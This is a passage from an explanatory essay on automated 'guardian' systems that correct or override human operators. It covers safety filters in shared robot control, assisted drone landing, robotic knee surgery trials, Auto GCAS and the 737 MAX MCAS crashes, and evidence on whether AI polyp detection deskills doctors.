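| The person steers to pass | Blending with α = 0.5 | Minimal-intervention filter |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cm to the left | Dead centre, hits the post | 60 cm to the left, unchanged |
| 10 cm to the left | 25 cm to the right, hits the post | 50 cm to the left |
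| 55 cm to the right | 57.5 cm to the right | 55 cm to the right, unchanged |

The filter needs information about what to avoid, but not about where the person is going. It has to predict what could follow each action, because an action that is harmless now can make a crash unavoidable a moment later. For example, a wheelchair that can slow by 1 metre per second each second needs half a metre to stop from 1 metre per second. When it is half a metre from a wall, the filter must therefore limit its speed to 1 metre per second.

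Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, designed a filter that guarantees a safe action will always be available at the next step. They tested it in a simulation with 66 people, an unusually large number for this field, and found improvements in performance, workload, trust and the feeling of being in control. The guarantee holds only where the software's description of the world is correct, so the filter can't protect anyone from a step in the floor that its sensors have missed. It can also get in the way when the user has a good reason to approach an obstacle, such as pulling up to a table.

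A filter that waits until the last moment may feel abrupt. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of simulated motor racing with 83 participants, distinguishes two kinds of filter. A last-resort filter acts only at the edge of the safe set and then ignores the driver's input, while a smoother filter intervenes less abruptly and takes that input into account. Pratt's blended envelope for cars uses the same idea as the smoother filter, but it loses some of the filter's main advantage, that a person doing nothing dangerous never feels it.

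Filters and goal assistance can also work together. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested combinations of the two with people operating a robot arm. One group of participants preferred no assistance, and the other preferred goal assistance combined with the study's new safety filter. Goal assistance without that filter got mixed reviews, and people complained of losing control when the robot departed from what they intended.

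The filter without goal assistance had the fewest collisions, but neither group liked it best. The researchers conclude that people accept help if it puts safety first and leaves them in control. This conclusion fits the second group better than the first, who wanted to operate the arm alone even though a safer option was available.

### Learning to help by trial and error

A filter stops a person from crashing, but it won't help them land a drone on a small platform. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea from safe actions to good ones. Their software learned by trial and error to estimate the value of each possible action, given the situation and what the person was doing. It then chose the action most similar to the person's from among those that were good enough:

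Value of the action ≥ (1 − *t*) × value of the best action

The worst available action has a value of zero, and other actions are valued relative to it. The tolerance *t* runs from 0, which allows only the best action, to 1, which allows any action. If *t* is 0.6 and the best action is worth 10, an action must be worth at least 4. The robot carries out a command worth 5 unchanged, but replaces a command worth 3 with the most similar action worth at least 4.

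Reddy and his colleagues tested this on *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. The software wasn't given the flags' location, so it had to work out the landing site from the player's commands. The researchers began with simulated players, including one that played well except that it was slow to change actions.

| Who was flying | Landed at the site | Crashed |
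|---|---|---|
| Slow simulated player alone | 15% | 75% |
| Software alone | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Both together | 28.7% | 18.6% |

Twelve people then played 30 rounds with the software and 30 without. All twelve landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less with its help. With that help, they also landed more often than the software did alone, but crashed more often too. The software was good at keeping the craft in the air but had no information about where to land. Some players found its behaviour inconsistent and thought its corrections to steady the craft slowed the descent too much. Such corrections are a mild form of false intervention, and a count of crashes wouldn't reveal them.

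In a second test, four people flew a real drone. They had to land it on a pad with its camera facing a particular object, such as a red chair. The software had the pad's location but no information about which object to face. Every participant did better with help, but they were trading control with the software, since the tolerance was 1 whenever they pressed a key and 0 when they didn't. People learned to turn the drone towards the object and then let go of the keys while the software landed it. This worked because the person and the software each did the part they were equipped to do, and neither had to watch for the other's mistakes.

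Later drone research had more participants. *From Novice to Skilled* (2023) describes an assistant that researchers trained on simulated users and then tested with 28 people flying a real drone. The pilots landed successfully 51.4% of the time without help and 98.2% of the time with it. This is a much larger effect than any guardian has had on ordinary roads, but landing on a platform is a narrow task, and many of the pilots struggled with it when unassisted.

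The newest systems start from large models that can already carry out many tasks. *SAPS* (2026) blends a person's joystick commands with those of a pretrained model that controls a robot arm. The researchers compared blending with plain remote control and with takeovers in a study of 14 people, who weren't told which method they were using. They also tried the system in one user's home.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) returns to the problem of guessing the user's goal. Its system uses a particle filter, which keeps many guesses at once and gives more weight to those that fit the person's latest movements. Eleven of the 12 users preferred this system to the alternatives, which included SAPS, and the twelfth preferred plain remote control. People spent less time steering, yet found the system about as intuitive as steering the arm themselves. Assistance did better here than with HERB,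 perhaps because the robot was better at identifying the goal. But the study was small, and the researchers were testing their own system.

Robots can also use the blending formula when a person is monitoring them. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), a robot carries out a task by itself while a person watches and intervenes if necessary. During an intervention, the robot blends the person's command with its own instead of handing over control completely, and engineers then use the combined action to train it further. This is supervised automation with shared control, and each correction may leave the person fewer errors to catch later.

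### A surgical tool with a boundary

In surgery, a filter can physically limit the surgeon's hand movements. To fit an artificial knee, a surgeon has to cut the bone so that the parts line up at the planned angle. According to The Engineer's *Robot knee surgery more accurate*, the Acrobot (short for Active Constraint Robot) helps by responding to the surgeon's movements and restricting them to a volume defined in advance. The surgeon does the cutting and can move the tool freely within that volume.

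*Hands-on robotic unicompartmental knee replacement* (Cobb et al., 2006) reports a randomised trial of the Acrobot in 28 partial knee replacements on 27 patients. The researchers used CT scans to measure how closely the leg's alignment matched the plan. All 13 knees in the robot group were within 2 degrees, compared with 6 of the 15 in the conventional group. If the robot had made no difference, the chance of all nine less accurate knees being in the conventional group would have been less than one in a thousand. Operations with the robot took longer, typically by about ten minutes according to *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty*, and the trial reported no harm from it.

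This is about as clear a success as a guardian can have, but it shows only that the robot kept surgeons to their plan. The trial was too small to settle whether patients' pain and movement improved, which is what matters to them. The RACER-Knee trial, published in August 2026, tested the Mako, a robotic arm that the surgeon also guides by hand, and was large enough to give a much better answer for total knee replacement. University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes as a surgeon* (2026) reports that the trial involved 339 patients and 33 surgeons at ten hospitals.

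| RACER-Knee | With the robot | Conventional surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference from planned alignment | 2.0° | 2.8° |
| Forgotten Joint Score after a year (higher is better) | 49.2 | 50.2 |
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 16 | 16 |
| Average extra time | 10.5 minutes | – |
| Average extra cost | About £950 | – |

The Forgotten Joint Score measures how far patients can forget in daily life that they have an artificial joint. After adjustment, the robot group scored 1.5 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.5 points lower to 4.5 higher. The researchers had looked for a difference of 12 points, and the interval rules out a benefit that large in the first year. They also took unusual care to hide from patients which operation they had received. *RACER-Knee Trial* (Vaishya, 2026) describes how patients in the conventional group had sham cuts where the robot's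 pins would have gone.

The robot reduced departures from the plan, but preventing them apparently made little difference to patients. Vaishya suggests this is because surgeons don't fully agree on the best alignment, and following an imperfect plan more exactly won't improve the result. The value of a guardian that enforces a plan is therefore limited by the quality of the plan. The comparison formula calls for the same caution, because a high catch rate has little value if the errors caught do no harm.

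Other studies have had results more favourable to robots. Bollars, Nathwani and colleagues, in *Imageless handheld robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty showed better clinical outcomes*, reported an advantage for a different, handheld robot in preliminary one-year results from a randomised trial. For partial replacements, Kanakala, Sugand and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Assisted Versus Manual Unicompartmental Knee Arthroplasty*, combined 34 studies covering 68,196 operations and found that the odds of a complication were 34% lower with a robot, though the confidence interval runs from 56% lower to only 1% lower. Most of the data almost certainly came from ordinary practice, given the number of operations, and the hospitals and patients that choose robots may differ from the rest. RACER-Knee is stronger evidence for total knee replacement, but it doesn't settle whether robots improve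 partial replacements or how long the joints last. Its researchers will follow the patients for ten years.

*Evidence for robots* describes an experiment by Karia and colleagues in which 16 inexperienced surgeons practised partial knee replacements on dry bones over three weeks. Half were randomly assigned to use a robot and half to use conventional methods. Both groups got faster, and the robot group placed the parts more accurately. But the experiment only compared surgeons who had a robot with surgeons who didn't, so it can't show whether the robot group had become better surgeons or would have made the usual errors without the robot.

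### What people learn with a robot's help

To find out whether people have learned from a robot's help, researchers have to remove the help and test them again. Many have done so with robots that guide a person's arm or leg through a movement, often for rehabilitation after an injury. *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction* (Fitzsimons, Kalinowska and colleagues, 2019) reviews this research and finds mixed results. Continuous guidance helped people in some experiments, especially when the task was hard for them or they had a severe impairment, but it interfered with learning in others. People may let the robot do the work, which researchers call slacking, and so get less practice at correcting their own errors.

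Some researchers have built robots that do the opposite and exaggerate people's errors. This has also improved learning in some experiments, though it seems to work better for people who already have some skill. They need the chance to make mistakes, whereas a beginner may need help to complete the task at all.

Fitzsimons and her colleagues tried a compromise, a robot that blocks wrong movements but never makes the right ones. People moved a robotic arm from side to side to control a cart on a screen, and had to swing up and balance a pendulum that hung from the cart. Software judged sixty times a second whether the person's push was helping. The robot allowed the push if it was helping. Otherwise the robot pushed back with equal force, so the cart's speed didn't change. Anyone who did nothing got no help from the robot and failed to balance the pendulum.

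They tested two versions of the filter. The lenient one allowed any push that still left a good way to finish the task, and the strict one allowed only pushes in roughly the direction an ideal controller would choose. *Online User Assessment for Minimal Intervention During Task-Based Robotic Assistance* (2018), which introduced the lenient version, suggested that such filters could avoid over-reliance and loss of skill because they leave skilled users alone.

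The filters helped while they were on. With the strict filter, people got the pendulum up in 79% of trials, compared with 35% without it. The effects were much smaller after the robot stopped helping.

| | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| People trained with the filter | 18 | 20 |
| Control group, practising without it | 10 | 13 |
| Test without the filter | Later the same day | About a week later |
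| Time taken to get the pendulum up | Trained group improved more | No significant difference |
| Time spent balancing | No significant difference in improvement | No significant difference |
| Average distance from the balanced state | Trained group improved more | 0.621 for the trained group, 0.629 for controls |

The last figure in the table is a difference of about 1%, and it was barely significant (p = 0.0499). Even that p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the test treated 990 trials from only 33 people as if they were independent. When Fitzsimons and her colleagues used an analysis that accounted for who did each trial, the overall difference between the groups was not significant on any measure. The trained group seemed to start the second session ahead on one measure of time spent near the goal, but the controls had caught up by the end.

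The paper concludes that the filter significantly improves learning. That conclusion is reasonable for the lenient version over a single day, but the one-week results don't support the claim that people got lastingly better at the task. Those results are more encouraging about whether people come to depend on the filter, because the trained group did no worse than people who had practised alone from the start, even though they had never practised without the filter before their second session.

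Research on both continuous guidance and blocking indicates that better performance with a robot's help is a poor measure of what someone has learned. It also suggests that learners need to make their own movements and some of their own mistakes. It is still unknown whether blocking errors teaches better than guiding, because Fitzsimons and her colleagues compared their filter only with unassisted practice. The experiments involved beginners learning for an hour or two, so they don't show whether years of assistance would weaken a skill someone already had.

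## Automatic systems that override pilots: Auto GCAS and MCAS

In most of the robot experiments, a mistaken correction delayed someone by a few seconds or annoyed them, but in an aircraft it can kill everyone on board. Two American systems that take control from pilots have had very different results. Auto GCAS (Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System) pulls up a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground, and its maker credits it with saving 13 pilots. MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that were climbing normally after take-off. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

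### How Auto GCAS works

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up or fixed their attention on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Warnings don't help an unconscious pilot, so Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed a system that needs no response. The Air Force began using it on F-16s in 2014.

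FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide from an effort to write open-source versions for other aircraft, divides the software into a monitor and a controller. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path and looks up the height of the ground below that path in an onboard database. If a collision is imminent, the controller takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. On the F-16 the pull is 5g, which makes pilots feel five times their normal weight. The system waits until the last moment, so it must estimate how much height the recovery will use.

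The designers of Auto GCAS set three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and avoid collisions. This order determines what the software does when its data are uncertain, and the designers accepted that it would fail to prevent some crashes so that it would cause fewer. If the software can't verify its data on the aircraft's attitude (the way the aircraft is pointing and banking), it switches itself off, because pulling "up" in an upside-down aircraft would cause a crash. If it can't establish that a collision is imminent, it leaves the pilot in control.

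The pilot can also override it. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study of how regulators could approve such systems for small civilian aircraft, likewise require a disconnect that returns control to the pilot immediately. They point out that no safety system has zero chance of doing harm. They propose judging this one as regulators judge systems that prevent mid-air collisions, by a risk ratio:

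Risk ratio = chance of a collision with the system ÷ chance of a collision without it

The numerator includes both the collisions the system fails to prevent and those it causes. The guardian in the comparison formula's invented example left 45 errors out of 200, which gives a ratio of about 0.22. A low ratio is good overall, but a system with one could still kill some people who would have been fine without it. That is a good reason to keep "do no harm" as a separate requirement.

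### How many pilots has it saved?

Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved by Auto GCAS. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli arm gave the same figures in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. AFRL's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. An earlier AFRL article had already counted ten aircraft, with the latest save in July 2020. Either such emergencies have become rarer since then or the public count is incomplete.

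One of the people saved was a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard who passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and began to pull up, and the student regained consciousness in time to pull harder. This pilot very probably would not have recovered without help. Counting other incidents as saves may depend more on someone's judgement that the pilot would have pulled up too late.

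AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of crashes of this kind. The VAIL guide reports that F-16s had no such crashes in the more than eight years after they received it. That record fits the 98% figure but can't confirm it. If there were 12 emergencies and the system prevented a crash in all of them, its true success rate could still be as low as about 78%, because a system with that rate would have a 5% chance of preventing all 12. Air Combat Command reports that in tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. Those tests show that it performs the manoeuvre reliably, but they don't measure how often it would interrupt a pilot who was in no danger.

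A crash in Michigan in December 2020 shows why a warning may not be enough. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) describes how an F-16 pilot became disoriented in cloud at night and dived into a forest. The aircraft's ground warning relied on a radar altimeter in its belly, which could not measure height above the ground at such a steep tilt. The pilot would therefore have received no warning from it. Some F-16s of the same version had a collision avoidance system, but this one did not.

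Auto GCAS might not have saved him either. His satellite navigation had failed, and he had just restarted the alignment of the unit that supplies the aircraft's attitude. A system designed to put "do no harm" first could well have switched itself off at that point. Data are more likely to be doubtful when something has already gone wrong, so switching the system off when its data are doubtful, which keeps it from causing crashes, can also disable it in an emergency.

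The military is nevertheless extending the system to more aircraft. The F-35 received it in 2019, and Aviation Week (2026) reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to Super Hornet and Growler jets.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

Boeing wanted the 737 MAX to handle like the previous 737, although its engines were larger and sat higher and farther forward. According to the US aviation regulator's summary of its review after the crashes (FAA, 2020), the new engines made the control column feel too light in a few unusual situations, such as near a stall. A wing stalls, losing lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. US rules require more resistance as pilots pull towards a stall than the MAX would have given by itself.

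Boeing met this requirement with software called MCAS. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot then had to pull harder on the column.

MCAS is therefore only partly comparable with Auto GCAS. Boeing designed it to adjust how the aircraft handled, not to catch pilot errors in general, so there is no count of crashes it prevented to compare with the two it helped cause. But like Auto GCAS, it monitored a flight that a person was controlling and moved the controls without the pilot's approval. The same faults would be dangerous in any system that does this.

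The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but each MCAS activation depended on only one of them. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. The pilot could stop it and raise the nose again with a thumb switch that moved the stabilizer electrically, a process called trimming. But releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again by a set amount, regardless of how far the stabilizer had already moved.

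Suppose each MCAS activation moves the stabilizer one unit nose-down. A pilot who trims it back a full unit each time can keep the aircraft level indefinitely, but one who trims it back only 0.3 units each time will be 3.5 units too far nose-down after five activations. The FAA found that the crew eventually could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

Pulling back on the control column didn't stop MCAS either. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, a study led from NASA by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, explains that if the autopilot wrongly trims the nose down, pulling back activates a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the trim motor. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that switch whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back could therefore stop one fault but not another that looked just like it, and a pilot who didn't know which system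 was moving the stabilizer couldn't predict whether it would work.

### Lion Air 610

Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor was a replacement that a repairer had miscalibrated. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport accident investigator, KNKT, notes that the aircraft had behaved similarly on its previous flight, after mechanics had fitted the sensor. The crew on that earlier flight landed safely, but the log mentioned neither the continuous stall warning nor their use of the checklist for a runaway stabilizer (one that moves by itself), according to the findings quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*.

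The pilots of Flight 610 didn't know that MCAS existed. Barshi and colleagues reconstruct the flight. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and it kept shaking throughout the flight. Within seconds, other alerts indicated that the captain's and first officer's instruments were showing different speeds and altitudes. The captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first officer had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that the pilots completed it.

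When the pilots raised the flaps, MCAS became active and pushed the nose down. The captain asked for the flaps to be partly lowered again, which stopped MCAS. The flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed down, but they were raised again and MCAS resumed. The captain countered it 21 times with the thumb switch, returning the stabilizer to a safe position each time, but never told the first officer what he was doing. Barshi and colleagues think he may not have been fully aware of it himself. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed back too little, and the aircraft soon dived into the sea.

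Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a fault like this within three seconds, in line with FAA guidance. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air crew took longer and that the assumption was wrong when MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing had classed the failure as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

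The three-second assumption made the pilots the last check on MCAS. Boeing relied on them to notice a rare error by the machine, identify it and correct it quickly, as people who supervise automation are expected to do. But these pilots didn't know about MCAS, and they had to diagnose the fault while a false stall warning shook the captain's control column.

### Ethiopian 302

On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to give crews a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The NTSB says Boeing told every operator of the 737 MAX about MCAS four months before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* says regulators required airlines to give pilots these instructions but did not require formal training. The crew of Flight 302 therefore should have known about the system, though they had probably never practised dealing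 with it.

The flight left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. The aircraft's left sensor began to give false readings soon after take-off, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. The flight data showed that the crew cut the power to the stabilizer motor, the main step in the procedure. They then couldn't turn the stabilizer back with the hand wheel, apparently because at that speed the air pressed too hard on the tail. They seem to have restored the power to trim electrically. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and they couldn't recover.

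Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the crew. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* says Ethiopia's final report gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to a faulty sensor reading. The NTSB, which took part because Boeing is American, replied that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* says the NTSB also pointed to the crew's management of engine thrust and the airline's training. The NTSB thought the sensor had probably failed because a bird knocked off its vane, and objected that the Ethiopian report had left out the evidence for this.

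The NTSB may be right that the crew could have saved the aircraft, since the crew on Lion Air's previous flight saved theirs. But only one of the three crews known to have faced this fault landed. Even an effective procedure is a weak defence if most crews don't manage to follow it promptly. The bird strike also makes the design look worse, because birds regularly hit aircraft and no pilot or mechanic can prevent every strike.

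### What Boeing changed

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and doesn't act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle of attack rises, and using the trim switch no longer resets it. It also stops before the stabilizer moves too far for the pilot to control the aircraft with the column alone.

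Boeing also added a check between the two flight control computers that can shut down wrong stabilizer commands from either computer, whether or not MCAS produced them. The alert that warns pilots when the sensors disagree now works on every 737 MAX. Boeing had meant it to be standard, but it had worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures, and US airline pilots had to complete special training before flying the aircraft again. The FAA also required every airline to test both sensors on each aircraft.

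The most important change was the FAA's requirement that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. This removed the three-second assumption from the safety case, which more training could not have done.

| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doubtful data** | Switches itself off | Acted on one sensor | Doesn't act if the two sensors disagree |
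| **What it does** | Rolls upright and pulls up | Pushed the nose down, with no effective limit on the total | Pushes the nose down within a limit |
| **Acting again** | Only if it predicts another collision | Five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming | Only after the angle of attack has fallen |
| **Pilot's override** | Returns control to the pilot | Trim switch stopped it briefly; pulling back did not; cutting the motor's power did | Column alone can counter it |
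| **Pilots' knowledge** | They know it is there | Lion Air crew had not been told; Ethiopian crew had written instructions | Required training |

Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* blames a single mistake in the original code, which let MCAS reset after the pilot trimmed, and argues that without it a false activation would have caused no trouble. The Lion Air flight partly supports this. The captain cancelled 21 activations in a row, so he could very probably have handled one. But the crew would still have faced a false stall warning and conflicting instruments, and even one activation near the ground could be dangerous if the pilots were slow to respond. Comparing the sensors prevents more of the trouble because it keeps MCAS from acting on the false reading at all.

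The repeated activations also show that an automatic system can wear pilots down even when they can override it. Boeing's *737 Updates* says pilots will "continue to have the ability to override MCAS at any time", and the Lion Air captain did override the original version again and again. But he could not stop it for good unless he knew to cut power to the motor. A better design would have treated his repeated trimming as evidence that he disagreed, and MCAS would have stopped activating.

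The table doesn't show that Auto GCAS's errors are also less dangerous, because they usually move the aircraft away from the ground. A needless pull-up could ruin a combat mission or bring the jet close to another aircraft, but the pilot normally has time to recover. A false activation of MCAS pushed an airliner towards the ground just after take-off. The chance that a false intervention does harm (*g* in the comparison formula) was therefore much higher for MCAS, so its false intervention rate needed to be much lower.

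### When a guardian should step in

A guardian that acts early has time to correct the aircraft gently, but it will often interrupt pilots who were about to correct it themselves. A guardian that acts late rarely does this, but if its data are slightly wrong or the recovery goes badly, it has little room left. The latest height at which it can start is roughly:

Trigger height = height lost in the recovery + (descent rate × delay before the aircraft responds) + safety buffer

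At one point before the Michigan crash, the F-16 was descending at 45 degrees and 550 knots, losing about 650 feet every second. According to the accident board, a 7g pull at that moment would have levelled it off within about 2,000 feet, while a 4g pull would have needed 3,500 to 4,000. A system that pulled at 7g could therefore wait two to three seconds longer than one that pulled at 4g.

Suppose the safety buffer is 500 feet and the aircraft responds instantly. The 7g system then takes over at 2,500 feet above the ground, and the 4g system at 4,000 feet or higher. A skilled pilot who plans to begin a 7g pull-up at 3,000 feet never triggers the first system, but the second takes over before the pull-up begins. Waiting longer leaves a thin margin, since an aircraft descending at 650 feet per second crosses the 500-foot buffer in less than a second. A terrain database that places a ridge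 500 feet too low would eliminate the buffer entirely.

LeClair and colleagues also conclude from military experience that, to avoid needless interventions, a system should pull about as hard as a pilot would in the same recovery. The team behind Auto GCAS decided early on that it had to be "nuisance free", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Pilots of small aircraft ignore or disable terrain warnings that go off too often, much as many drivers switch off lane departure prevention. A system that triggers early can therefore prevent fewer crashes than one that triggers late, even though it leaves more room for each recovery.

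A late trigger probably also discourages pilots from relying on the system, because few would choose to depend on a violent pull-up just above the ground. A warning before the pull-up would give an alert pilot the chance to act, and LeClair and colleagues include one in their design. But each second of warning either reduces the margin or requires an earlier trigger. MCAS could not have been delayed until the last moment, because Boeing needed it to change the feel of the column well before a stall. It could still have given a signal when it was acting, and Barshi and colleagues suggest a clear cockpit indication as one way to help pilots understand what such a system does.

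Small aircraft can't pull up harder, because their autopilots generally stay below 2g and their engines are too weak for a steep climb, but they fly slowly enough to turn tightly. The VAIL guide therefore describes a system with at least three escape routes: climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right. For an aircraft flying towards a ridge, a straight climb might have to start 20 seconds before impact, while a left turn would still work at eight seconds. A system that can only climb straight ahead would then have to interrupt the pilot 12 seconds earlier than one that can also turn.

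LeClair and colleagues report that flight tests of an experimental version support this idea, with few needless interventions in 53 flights totaling about 61 hours. The system avoided terrain when testers recreated real fatal crashes, but the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. Sixty-one hours is far too short to measure the rate of rare false interventions. If the system wrongly took over once every thousand hours on average, a test of that length would have about a 94% chance of including none.

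## Colonoscopy with AI and the loss of unaided skill

Auto GCAS takes over so rarely that pilots have little chance to get used to its help. Software that looks for polyps during a colonoscopy can help a doctor several times a day, so it is a better test of the idea that people keep their skills as long as they do the task themselves.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera to the far end of the colon, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. *Computer-aided detection* software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still steers the camera, judges whether each marked spot is a polyp and decides what to do, so this is a guardian arrangement.

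A spelling checker flags a word only after the writer has typed it, but polyp-detection software may point out a polyp before the doctor has had a chance to find it. According to heise online's *Colonoscopy study*, one German system typically detects a polyp in 130 milliseconds, which is faster than most people can react to anything they see.

A doctor's skill at colonoscopy is usually judged by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of their procedures in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

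### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors who use AI get worse at working without it. Four Polish centres had introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, in which it switched on automatically only on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures after the change. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

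| | Before AI | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). If the software caused this, it raised the doctors' own error rate, which the comparison formula treats as fixed.

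The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, after (6.3 per 100 colonoscopies) as before (6.2). Any extra misses were therefore probably among the less dangerous growths.

### Other explanations for the drop

The trial randomised which days had AI but not the comparison between before and after, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795.

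Budzyń and colleagues reply that they adjusted for age and sex, and that the later patients included more men and more people under sedation, both of which should have raised the detection rate. But they could adjust only for differences they had recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. The doctors may also have rushed because of the larger caseload, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the colon.

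The results with AI on are another reason to suspect that the mix of patients changed. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the software should have kept the detection rate at 28.4% or higher, but it was 25.3%. Either the doctors had become worse even with AI, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

The drop was also uneven across centres. The centre with the highest initial rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%. Without that centre, the overall rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a drop that is no longer statistically significant. Unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average on their own, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened. Still, the rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

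*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that three-month periods leave room for seasonal variation, and therefore treats the result as an early signal. Budzyń and colleagues defend the short periods by arguing that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons. That is reasonable, but the doctors' experience also makes it hard to believe that they lost a skill built up over decades so quickly. They may have kept the ability and become less careful about using it. In The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk described the drop as "a genuine change in behavior".

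### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
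|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was gone. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes a drop as large as the Polish one. But the studies measured different things, and the Norwegian one left out polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. The results for the less experienced doctors are weaker evidence because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and about two years of ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

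Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect wears off once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from using the software, so they may never have depended on it.

Results from Japan make the idea of a temporary effect less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that had the software in half its colonoscopy rooms. Detection without AI did not decline over three years and 4,712 matched procedures, even though the software remained in use in the other rooms. Doctors who had started with high detection rates got better at working without it.

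*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, calls the result reassuring but points out that it comes from one hospital and that the research team included developers of the software. The study also had no group of doctors who never used AI, so ordinary improvement over three years could have masked a loss. The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy is weak because one short study found it and two longer ones didn't.

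### What the software adds while it is on

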